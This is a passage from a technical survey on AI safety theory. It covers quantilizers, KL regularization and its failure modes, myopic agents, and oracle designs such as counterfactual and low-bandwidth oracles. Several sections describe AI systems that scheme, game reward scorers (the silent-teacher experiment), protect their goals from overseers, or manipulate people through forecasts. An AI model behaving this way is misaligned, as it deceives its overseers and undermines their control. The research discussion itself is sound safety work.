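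The result also depends on what the agent believes about errors in its utility function. If it believes the error is small for every action the base distribution might produce, the same mathematics leads to ordinary maximizing over those actions. So the agent keeps randomizing only while it thinks its utility function could be badly wrong about rare actions.

Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that the post had hidden most of the difficulty in its assumption about average error. If the assumption is true, an ordinary quantilizer is already stable in the way that matters, because a plan to build an optimizer with terrible results would make the average error large unless its base probability were very low. The hard part is finding a base distribution that satisfies the assumption. Gillen expects that simple distributions over policies won't separate plans that build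 optimizers from plans that don't, so most of the top-ranked plans will build one. Testing whether a base distribution is safe is also risky, because it means running the distribution many times, including its most dangerous behaviour.

Another commenter asked what would happen if the base distribution always included modifying oneself into something else. A quantilizer would then modify itself too. By the strict definition, a quantilizer isn't reflectively stable, since it can pick a plan that replaces it. *Mild optimization* claims only that a quantilizer "isn't just as happy" to become a maximizer as to stay a quantilizer. This is true when becoming a maximizer is rare in the base distribution, but nothing in the algorithm ensures that it is rare.

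### Averages and caps

Many AI developers already keep trained systems close to a trusted policy, though usually by a different method. KL regularization limits or penalizes the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from a base policy:

KL(new ‖ base) = Σ P_new(*a*) × ln[P_new(*a*) / P_base(*a*)]

KL divergence measures how many times more likely the new policy has made each action, on a logarithmic scale in nats, and averages this over the actions the new policy takes. A quantilizer limits the largest increase, while KL regularization limits only the average.

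The difference matters for rare actions. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 makes the actions it keeps 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence from the base distribution is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of launching an unrestrained optimizer. The quantilizer can raise that chance to at most 0.01%, but another agent with a KL budget of 4.6 nats can raise it to about 38% if it uses the whole budget on that action.

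*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares KL regularization with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared divergence averages the increase itself instead of its logarithm, so it counts large increases much more heavily. An agent with the same chi-squared divergence as the quantilizer could raise the probability of a launch to about 1%. In tests on five tasks with faulty rewards, the chi-squared penalty often worked better than KL. Penalties based on which states the agent reaches, as in Kosoy's work, consistently worked better than penalties based only on its actions.

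### What an imitation can't rule out

So far the base policy has been the trusted policy itself, but in practice developers have to use a model trained to imitate it. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that KL regularization to such a model can fail even if the imitation is as good as the evidence allows. They described KL regularization as standard for all leading language models at the time.

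Part of the trouble is that KL divergence isn't symmetric. Training ensures that an imitation gives a reasonable probability to whatever the humans did, but the imitation can also give some probability to things they would never do. Suppose the imitation takes some action with probability 0.005 that the humans never take. An agent that matches the imitation exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but infinite KL divergence from the humans.

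The main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could be producing the humans' actions. It gives more initial weight to shorter programs and reduces the weight of those that predict badly. An agent then pursues some utility function while staying close to this imitator. Suppose an event *E* happens for the first time, such as the delivery robot's first snowfall. For any value *v* below the best achievable, there is a policy that achieves more than *v* and satisfies

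KL(policy ‖ imitator) ≤ *d* + K(*U*) + K(*E*) + K(*vξ*) bits

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, in this case the utility function, the event, or the product of *v* and *ξ*. Here *ξ* is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant *d* covers the code for planning. The K of the product is the hardest to estimate, but adjusting *v* can make the product simpler.

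The proof takes any program that predicts human drivers and adds a few lines that make it switch, once it has snowed, to whatever behaviour gets nearly the highest utility. Before the first snowfall, the original and altered programs make identical predictions, so evidence can't distinguish them. The imitator must therefore keep giving weight to the altered program, less than the original's only by a factor that depends on the length of the extra code. When it snows, the agent can follow the altered program's behaviour, and it incurs the penalty for switching only once.

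Suppose the extra code takes 1,000 bits. If an agent imitated humans perfectly, a KL limit of only one bit a day would leave it with 1,000 unused bits in less than three years. A quantilizer that chose its whole policy at once with *q* = 0.01 could use only 6.6 bits. But if it quantilized every step separately, it could use 1,000 bits in 151 steps.

More training data hardly helps, because it only uses up some of the simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even a very distant event can have a short description, such as "the clock reaches step 10¹⁰⁰". Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

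### The silent teacher

They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, which was close to the best language model available at the time. One copy of the model played a student, and an agent with Mixtral as its base policy played the teacher. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent's reward was based on that score. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

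The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the program scored an empty reply as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence and very little to continue it. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it used almost its whole budget trying to force complete silence but couldn't.

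A budget of 10 nats lets an agent settle on behaviour that the base policy produces about once in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." The agent therefore probably diverged much more from real teachers than from the model that imitated them.

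When GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations, it rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agents' 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat agents' 84.7% of the time. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations but kept the same total budget, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. So a low KL divergence per word gives little reassurance about how an agent will behave in a long conversation.

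The experiment confirms that an agent can turn an imitation towards simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, with only a small divergence from the original imitation. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm the whole theory. In particular, it didn't show that behaviour is simple *because* it earns nearly the highest reward, and the theorem depends on this in the most dangerous cases.

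### Asking for help

Their proposed remedy replaces the imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of programs that still seem plausible and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose one program assigns probability 0.7 to a human driver turning left and 0.3 to turning right, and another assigns 0.4 and 0.6. The pessimistic imitator gives left 0.4 and right 0.3. These add up to 0.7, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 it asks a human what to do.

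If the set includes a correct model of the humans, the pessimistic imitator never makes an action more likely than the humans do. An agent within a given KL budget of this imitator is therefore within the same budget of the humans. If the correct model was among the programs to begin with, the designers can make it as likely as they want that it always stays in the set. A quantilizer would benefit too, because a cap based on the pessimistic imitator's probabilities is at least as strict as one based on the humans' probabilities.

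The drawback is that the agent can't always act by itself. It asks less often as it learns, and the sum of its cubed probabilities of asking, over all time, is finite. But nobody knows a practical way to build even a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that comparing several trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible. They also expect the method to limit how far an AI could surpass humans.

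Imitation without further optimization may be much less dangerous. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. Their view is compatible with the earlier theorem because an imitator may give a tiny probability to some terrible plan and almost never act on it, while an agent that optimizes has a reason to seek that plan out.

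### From cautious choices to cautious rewards

How to train a quantilizer is still an open problem, as one of the proposal's authors noted in the comments on a Forethought newsletter about risk-averse AI. But best-of-*N* sampling, a common technique for language models, comes close to quantilizing. It draws *N* responses from a model and returns the one with the highest score. A response can win only if it is among the *N* drawn, so the method makes no response more than *N* times as likely as it would be in a single draw. Best-of-100 therefore has the same 100-fold cap as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01.

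That cap still allows responses that score well but are bad. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses this by lowering the score of any response that looks unusual for the model, instead of keeping the choice of responses close to the model's own distribution. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the scoring system to be pessimistic and then lets the language model maximize the score. KL regularization improved the results a great deal with an ordinary scoring system, but the model did better without it when the scoring system was pessimistic.

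These methods return to maximizing, with a more cautious utility function. They can work well if the scores are low wherever the true value is low, but if the scoring system overrates a single bad response, a maximizer can put all its probability on it. A quantilizer would still give that response at most 1/*q* times its original probability.

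## Does a myopic agent start to plan ahead?

A myopic agent usually maximizes something, but its objective counts only the present step or the present episode, which is a stretch of activity such as one game or one working day. The agent has no motive of its own to become far-sighted. It can still start to plan ahead because of how developers train it, or because they ask it to copy someone who plans ahead.

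### Objective, training and cognition

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the usual objective at step *t* is the return:

G(*t*) = r(*t*) + γ × r(*t*+1) + γ² × r(*t*+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 now, so the agent waits. With γ = 0, the later reward is worth nothing, so the agent takes the 1.

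In *Open Problems with Myopia*, AI safety researchers Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger explain the appeal of myopic agents by imagining a button that gives the agent a reward of +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press the button gives up reward now to get more later. An AI that behaved well during training in order to misbehave after release would be making the same kind of trade, so Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press the button.

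To get a myopic agent, developers can train a system myopically, rewarding each action only for its immediate results. They hope this will produce myopic cognition, meaning that the system considers only the present when it decides, but it may not. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith imagines developers training a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes. The model might learn to want as many coins as possible in that time, or as many as possible over all time. Both goals could lead to the same reward, so training would not necessarily correct the longer-term one. Similarly, evolution never selected for effects a trillion years away, yet some people care about them.

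Researchers disagree about which goal is more likely. Carlsmith mentions that the longer-term goal might be simpler, since it has no time limit to specify. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives a reason to expect the shorter-term one. An AI with a longer-term goal needs some extra reasoning, such as "seek reward only while it serves my goal". If that reasoning never changes what the AI does in training, it may gradually disappear.

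Even true myopia only limits when an agent's results have to arrive. In a comment on Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), the researcher Abram Demski objected that a system with a one-second horizon would use up all the world's resources in the first half second if that helped it during the second half. No existing system could do this, but it means that the safety of a short horizon depends on how much the agent can do within it.

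### A successor that comes too late to matter

Suppose the delivery robot counts only today's parcels. After its last delivery, it could install a program that counts all future parcels. With the new program, the robot would deliver more parcels over the coming year but no more today, so both choices have the same expected utility. The robot has no reason to replace its short-sighted goal or to protect it, which makes it reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

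Even a small effect on today's deliveries would decide whether the robot installs the program. It would refuse if installation took ten minutes of driving time, but accept if the program came with a map update that allowed one more delivery today. Like a satisficer, the robot might also build a far-sighted helper to speed up the day's work and leave the helper running in the evening. The danger is that the robot doesn't care what happens after today, and designers could reduce this danger by attaching an immediate penalty to self-modification and to building helpers.

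Losses don't give the robot a reason to start planning ahead either. Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, notes that a patient agent can money-pump one that discounts the future steeply. For example, a trader could offer the robot one extra parcel today in exchange for next month's fuel. The robot would accept, because it gains by its own standard. Next month its tank will be empty, but by then the sale will be in the past, and the robot would make the same kind of deal again.

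Xu and Hubinger consider another motive for self-replacement. Newcomb's problem gives an agent that follows causal decision theory a reason to switch to another theory. But an agent that counts only one step has this reason only if the switch, the prediction and the reward all fall within that step.

An agent with a longer horizon can have a reason to constrain its later self if that horizon will shrink. Suppose that on Monday the robot counts parcels through Wednesday, but from Tuesday onward it will count only the current day's. Servicing the van on Tuesday would mean 2 fewer parcels that day and 5 more on Wednesday. On Monday the robot favours the service, which adds 3 parcels to its total, but it can predict that it will refuse on Tuesday. It therefore has a reason to book a service that it can't cancel, or to rewrite itself so that it still counts Wednesday's parcels on Tuesday.

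Such conflicts don't always lead the robot to plan further ahead. If it always counts only today's and tomorrow's parcels, then on Monday it counts the loss of 2 parcels on Tuesday but not the gain on Wednesday. On Tuesday it will count both, so on Monday it would rather make its Tuesday self *more* short-sighted. There is no conflict if the robot counts every parcel up to a fixed deadline, such as Friday evening, because it then values the remaining parcels the same way each day.

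### Why learning is often short-sighted

Demski uses "partial agency" for optimizing through some channels of influence while ignoring others. For example, a myopic agent ignores its influence on later rewards, and a good forecaster revises its beliefs to fit the world without steering events to make them true. Demski had long tended to assume that "all agents want to be full agents", and that attempts to engineer partial ones would therefore fail. In *Partial Agency*, Demski asks why partial agency is so common if that is true.

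Part of the answer comes from supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. Suppose a slightly worse answer to one question would make the next question much easier. Training weakens the parts of the network that produced the worse answer. On the next question, it strengthens whatever parts answer correctly, including parts that did nothing to make the question easier, which Demski compares to parasites. The parts that gave the worse answer take the whole penalty but share the benefit, so they will tend to disappear. Reinforcement learning with a longer horizon is different because it credits earlier actions for later rewards.

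Demski tentatively concludes that selection processes produce partial agents by default. Learning requires many similar attempts with feedback on each, which favours whatever works within a single attempt. This is a good reply to the claim that every learner tends towards full foresight, but Demski doesn't claim that all learning produces partial agents.

One exception might be an inner optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. The parasites could not easily compete with it, because a single structure would both set up the easy question and benefit from it. It could also give myopic answers throughout training while valuing later results. Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that a system can also cheat without looking ahead, for instance by overwriting the stored "correct" answer to the present question. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because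 a goal that refers to a location in the computer's memory is complicated and training tends to produce simpler goals.

### Cooperating with yesterday's self

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether myopic learners stay myopic when the training method changes. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data it will later receive. Such a change may improve the system's score, which gives it an incentive to cause the shift. The incentive is "hidden" if the system doesn't learn to pursue it.

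In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best prediction for both is 0, but if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 next time. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the present squared error and removes the whole variance of the other number from the next error. A far-sighted learner would therefore predict above 0.5 if that variance was more than 0.25, while a myopic learner never would.

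The other test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The learning rule used a discount factor of γ = 0, which ignores future rewards, so the agent was supposed to defect.

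With ordinary training, the learners almost always behaved myopically in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often began to give up present reward for later reward, although neither the reward nor the learners' own training rule had changed. More frequent replacement made this more common.

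The outer loop had this effect even when it compared learners after every step, because an agent's present move is evidence about its previous one. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it probably scores 0, while a habitual defector probably scores −1/2, and the outer loop copies the cooperator. Krueger and colleagues also tried replacing this loop with one that adjusted the learners to increase their total reward. Cooperation appeared again when the total covered several steps, but not when it covered only one.

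The same correlation misled one algorithm that had no outer loop, Q-learning. It estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If the previous move were equally likely to be either action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But repeated defection earns −1/2 and repeated cooperation earns 0, so the two estimates can end up close. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

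These agents had not started to plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, the whole policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting, so the agent could not represent the future. Selection still made its behaviour far-sighted. The experiments are therefore evidence about the effects of selection, but they did not test whether an agent would rewrite itself.

The remedy was "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next and gains no advantage over its rivals. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most settings, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and a comparison after every step.

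Context swapping did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news site. Showing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. A recommender could therefore improve its accuracy by learning about its readers or by ending up with more predictable ones. Population-based training produced better accuracy sooner, but also changed the readership and its interests faster. At equal accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused larger changes than the others when accuracy was above 60%, and smaller changes when it was below. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that any recommender would change the readers somewhat.

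### Where an episode ends

These results are from small systems, but they expose an ambiguity in the word "episode" that also matters for large ones. Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode", a natural unit such as one conversation, from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training pushes a model to optimize. Developers choose the intuitive episode but have to find the incentivized one by examining the training process and running experiments.

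In Carlsmith's example, an agent can take 1 point each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If yesterday's agent was generous, today's agent chooses between 10 points and 11. If not, it chooses between 0 and 1. Selfishness earns an extra point either way, so a basic policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more likely, should learn to be selfish. Carlsmith is not certain that this reasoning holds for every version of the method. Outer loops can reverse the result, although Carlsmith expects them to exert much weaker pressure than the main training process. Researchers who try several algorithms and keep the best one also act as a weak outer loop.

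The two kinds of episode can easily differ in language models. A language model's basic training task is to predict the next token, but Carlsmith points out that the standard architecture lets the computation at one token help with later ones, and that training rewards this help. Someone who treats each token as an episode could therefore wrongly assume that the model never has a reason to look further ahead.

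Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which can cover part of one conversation or the combined work of many conversations. An AI that wants reward for the episode has a reason to make long plans if it regards its entire deployment as one episode. An AI that wants only the return on its current action might be safer, because taking over the world in one action is nearly impossible. But if the only reward comes at the end, every action in the episode has the same return, so both AIs behave alike. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares both kinds of AI with "schemers", which seek reward only to serve some further goal. Instances of the first two kinds generally don't share a goal, and early on they are easier to defend against than schemers. They would still pose an enormous risk if they were far more capable than humans.

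An agent can also connect episodes by reasoning about them. Xu and Hubinger imagine that agents face the button in successive episodes and know they all think alike. If all of them press it, each gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if none do, each gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's won't press the button, even though it cares only about its own episode. Uncertainty about the time can have the same effect. If pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past that step expects to lose more than the 1 point it gains.

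Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory that rules out such reasoning. One commenter doubted that this would be any easier than giving the agent good goals. Another expected ordinary policy-gradient training to discourage the reasoning, since agents that press the button earn more in each episode. But this commenter thought selection among whole policies might bring it back.

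### Copying someone who plans

A myopic agent may also produce long-term plans because its present task requires them. Suppose the delivery robot's only aim is to do what a human driver would do next. If the driver would save fuel for a long trip on Friday, the robot saves fuel too. It may need a good model of the driver's planning, but it places no value on the trip.

Hubinger considers training a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help. A far-sighted imitator would try to make the person easier to predict. It might return a blank answer so that it had to predict only the person and not the effect of its own advice. A myopic imitator just tries to match the person's present answer, so myopia makes this design more useful. But myopia doesn't make the imitation accurate. Xu and Hubinger describe an agent that sees someone buy paperclips, concludes that humans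 acquire paperclips, and tries to turn the universe into paperclips.

Developers can also base a myopic agent's immediate reward on the expected long-term effects of its actions. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that immediately rewards a model for actions that seem likely to increase long-term profit. *MONA* (2025) likewise combines short-sighted optimization with far-sighted reward. The company's model may learn to pursue high ratings or the profit itself, and Carlsmith thinks that using short episodes to train long-term optimization makes a model more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode.

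Suppose a manager scores the delivery robot every evening on how well it has prepared for the rest of the month. Even if the robot wants only tonight's score, it will plan the month's routes because the score depends on them, but it will abandon the plan tomorrow if something else scores better. If it has come to want the month's deliveries themselves, it has a reason to protect its plan, even from the manager. The robot can hand in the same plan and get the same score tonight in either case, so the manager can't tell from these which goal it has.

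## Does an oracle become an agent?

An oracle that only answers questions can still change the world, because people act on its answers. Whether it has an incentive to steer those changes, as an agent would, depends on how its designers score the answers. Making the oracle myopic does not remove the incentive, because a single answer can influence the event it is about.

### Tools that suggest plans

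In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had neglected a safer kind of AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this part of the critique. Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called such a system a tool and compared it with an agent:

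- A tool calculates which action would score highest, given a fixed set of data, and then explains the calculation to the user.
- An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action.

Programmers can separate calculating from acting in almost all modern software, and Karnofsky saw no reason why very capable AI should be different. If a tool needs more data, it can suggest collecting some. If people want a better tool, they can run the current one through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement that end with another tool.

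Karnofsky also contrasted tools with oracles, which people at the time usually imagined as confined AIs with goals of their own. A tool would have no goals, and so no reason to trick anyone. But if an oracle is any system that only answers questions, then a tool is an oracle that answers with plans.

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that the simple description hides four difficult parts: working out what the user wants, predicting what each action would lead to, searching through far more plans than any computer can check, and explaining the chosen plan. Explaining the plan causes much of the trouble. If a tool reports that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check the claim. Designers could insist on plans that users understand, but then the tool needs a way to score explanations, and it will choose what to say partly by predicting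 how the user will react.

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that the patient will soon die whatever they do, and the patient commits suicide. This outcome literally satisfies the request, since the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

This failure occurs only if the tool chooses its words for the effect they will have on people. A program that ranks treatments and prints the list in a fixed format doesn't compare how people would react to different lists. Karnofsky's separation therefore works while the display is fixed, but fails once the system also optimizes its explanation for its effects.

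### A plan that contains an agent

Armstrong had argued that satisficers would become maximizers. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), he made what he called a somewhat weaker argument about tools. Suppose a delivery company asks a planning tool for the best way to deliver next year's parcels with the money, vans and staff it has. The tool is also one of the company's resources, perhaps the most capable. A plan that lets the tool control the vans directly may deliver more parcels than any plan in which a dispatcher has to read and approve its instructions. Armstrong concluded that for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

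This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might describe a complicated new system that includes a copy of the tool's software. It might also lead the staff to consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so closely, that the tool runs the company in practice.

All of this concerns only which plan the tool ranks first. Suppose direct control would deliver 10 parcels an hour and the dispatcher's way 8, so the tool ranks direct control first. If the company chooses the second plan anyway, the tool has still done its job, which was to rank the plans correctly. It has an incentive to get the first plan adopted only if its score depends on what people do with the list.

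Armstrong moved too quickly from the first claim to the second. His post concludes that the tool is motivated to make people turn it into an agent, but it mentions the extra condition only earlier, in a remark that the tool might hide its intentions "depending on how we've programmed the tool AI's preferences". In the comments, one reader objected that tools are passive by default, and that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest a plan that turns it into an agent. Both were right, since someone else would have to carry out the plan. Armstrong added that the argument certainly works in a toy example, and that the real question was how far it applies beyond one.

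A company that follows an AI tool's plan without understanding it could still build a dangerous agent by accident. Careful checking can prevent this if the tool has no incentive to get its plan approved, but checking is much harder if it does.

### Forecasts that change events

Oracles that make forecasts can have such a reason even if nobody intended it. Designers usually score forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability it believes. Squared error is a common example. If the forecast is *p*, the error is (1 − *p*)² when the event happens and *p*² when it doesn't. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.3 expects an error of 0.21 if it reports 0.3 and 0.25 if it reports 0.5.

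This works only if the forecast has no effect on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 and that most later work also relies on it. A forecast that changes what it predicts is called performative. For example, if a trusted oracle announces that a bank will probably collapse, savers may withdraw their money and cause the collapse.

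Suppose the bank collapses with probability 0.1 if the published forecast is below 0.5, and with probability 0.95 otherwise. Two forecasts are accurate:

| Published forecast | Probability of collapse | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475 |

An oracle that accounts for its own influence publishes 0.95, and the bank almost certainly collapses. The oracle doesn't need a goal involving the bank to do this. It chooses the forecast that makes the outcome more certain because that lowers its error. If the two probabilities were 0.02 and 0.7 instead, the same oracle would publish 0.02 and help save the bank.

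Now suppose the oracle's objective is to match its forecast to the probability of a collapse, treating that probability as fixed. If savers are calm, the probability is 0.1. The oracle publishes 0.1, because publishing 0.95 would appear to have an expected error of 0.8125. If an earlier forecast of 0.95 has already caused a panic, the oracle takes 0.95 as given and publishes it again. Its starting point determines which forecast it ends up at, and its objective gives it no incentive to switch to the other.

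### Better scoring rules

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examined how far a different scoring rule can solve this problem. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after publication, as both 0.1 and 0.95 are in the example. In their own bank example, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected squared error, so a squared-error rule gives no reason to prefer the one in which the bank probably survives.

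The forecast with the best expected score may be inaccurate. Suppose the probability of a strike is 0.15 plus half of the published forecast. The only accurate forecast is 0.3, with an expected squared error of 0.21. If the oracle publishes 0 instead, the probability and the expected squared error both fall to 0.15, so it scores better by forecasting that a strike is impossible than by forecasting accurately.

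Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, in which the only accurate forecast doesn't get the best score. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated kinds of influence, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, designers can choose a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as they like. But the penalty for the same mistake then varies enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the inaccuracy as small as designers like. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds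 a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but its model has only two outcomes and includes audits.

The alternative is to change what the oracle optimizes. Training can hold the probabilities fixed while it adjusts the forecast, then update the probabilities and repeat. Under suitable conditions, this leads to accurate forecasts without rewarding the oracle for choosing one fixed point over another. It is still difficult to get a trained system to work this way internally. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an oracle that ignores its own influence would be ideal for safety, but it is unlikely to arise by default and nobody knows how to train for it.

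### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and a co-author tried to make an oracle safe even if it is as dangerous as possible. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it maximizes its reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. Their "counterfactual oracle" works like this:

1. The oracle writes its answer.
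2. Usually, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then read the answer.
3. Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, *o*)

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule that compares the answer *o* with the true value F. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by writing an answer that influences readers. It still maximizes, but its objective no longer counts the effects of being read.

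In a small experiment, a neural-network oracle learned to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast if people did. The oracle learned to predict profits almost perfectly for the unread case, but its published forecasts were wrong. For example, if a company would earn 6 with its forecast unread, the oracle would forecast 6, and publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but training didn't reward the oracle for making it.

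So the oracle describes a world in which nobody has read its answer. In *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles, Armstrong conceded that the answer might not mean anything real to its readers. The answer is still useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to prove false, because they hope to prevent what the oracle predicts. It also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

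People can only ask questions whose answers the automatic system can judge, and that system must be safe from manipulation. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment even when nobody has read the answer. After an erasure, the operators also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. They can follow that rule in their own laboratory, but *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that building one oracle would be evidence that others could exist.

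Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers that the designers believe contains nothing dangerous. If the list names 10 companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week, the reward could be (10 − *r*)/9, where *r* is the chosen company's actual rank. The best choice earns 1 and the worst 0.

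This oracle can't give detailed answers, explain itself or discuss what the question means. Its reward also has to depend on one answer at a time. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Two oracles limited to 5 bits each are also less safe than one, because together they can send any of 1,024 messages. Even a short answer can be self-fulfilling. If the only permitted answers are "the bank will collapse" and "the bank will survive", giving the first may be enough to start a panic. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this design for questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

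### A predictor without goals

Both of those designs restrain an oracle that may already have dangerous goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a system that never develops such goals. This "Scientist AI" has two parts. One generates theories that might explain a fixed set of data, and the other answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to short theories that fit the data well. The system treats a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it, and estimates separately whether the sentence is true. This is meant to let the system explain how people pursue their goals without adopting them. The system keeps no memory between questions.

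Bengio and colleagues note that an accurate predictor may still have a choice among self-fulfilling forecasts. They suggest asking about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no influence, much as the counterfactual oracle does, and using a second copy of the system to judge whether publishing the answer would cause harm. The hypothetical world must not contradict the data. If that world has zero probability, the probability of anything within it is 0 divided by 0, so the system could give any answer without being wrong.

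One of the theories could also contain a hidden agent. Bengio and colleagues reply that each extra bit in a theory halves its initial weight, so 10 bits of hidden instructions would reduce that weight by a factor of 1,024, and real agency would need many more bits. Such theories are therefore unlikely but still possible. Bengio and colleagues also warn that asking the system for plans could bring back the risks of goal-seeking, even though it has no reward function. Armstrong's planning tool has the same weakness.

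A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), sets stricter rules for training. Developers may not reward, rank or select versions of the predictor by what happens after they publish its answers. They may not even choose the version with the fewest errors after release, since that could favour a predictor that makes events easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training show how such selection can reward influence that no single learner was supposed to seek.

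The follow-up also handles self-fulfilling forecasts differently. A forecast *q* is consistent if

*q* = Q(event | the system publishes *q*)

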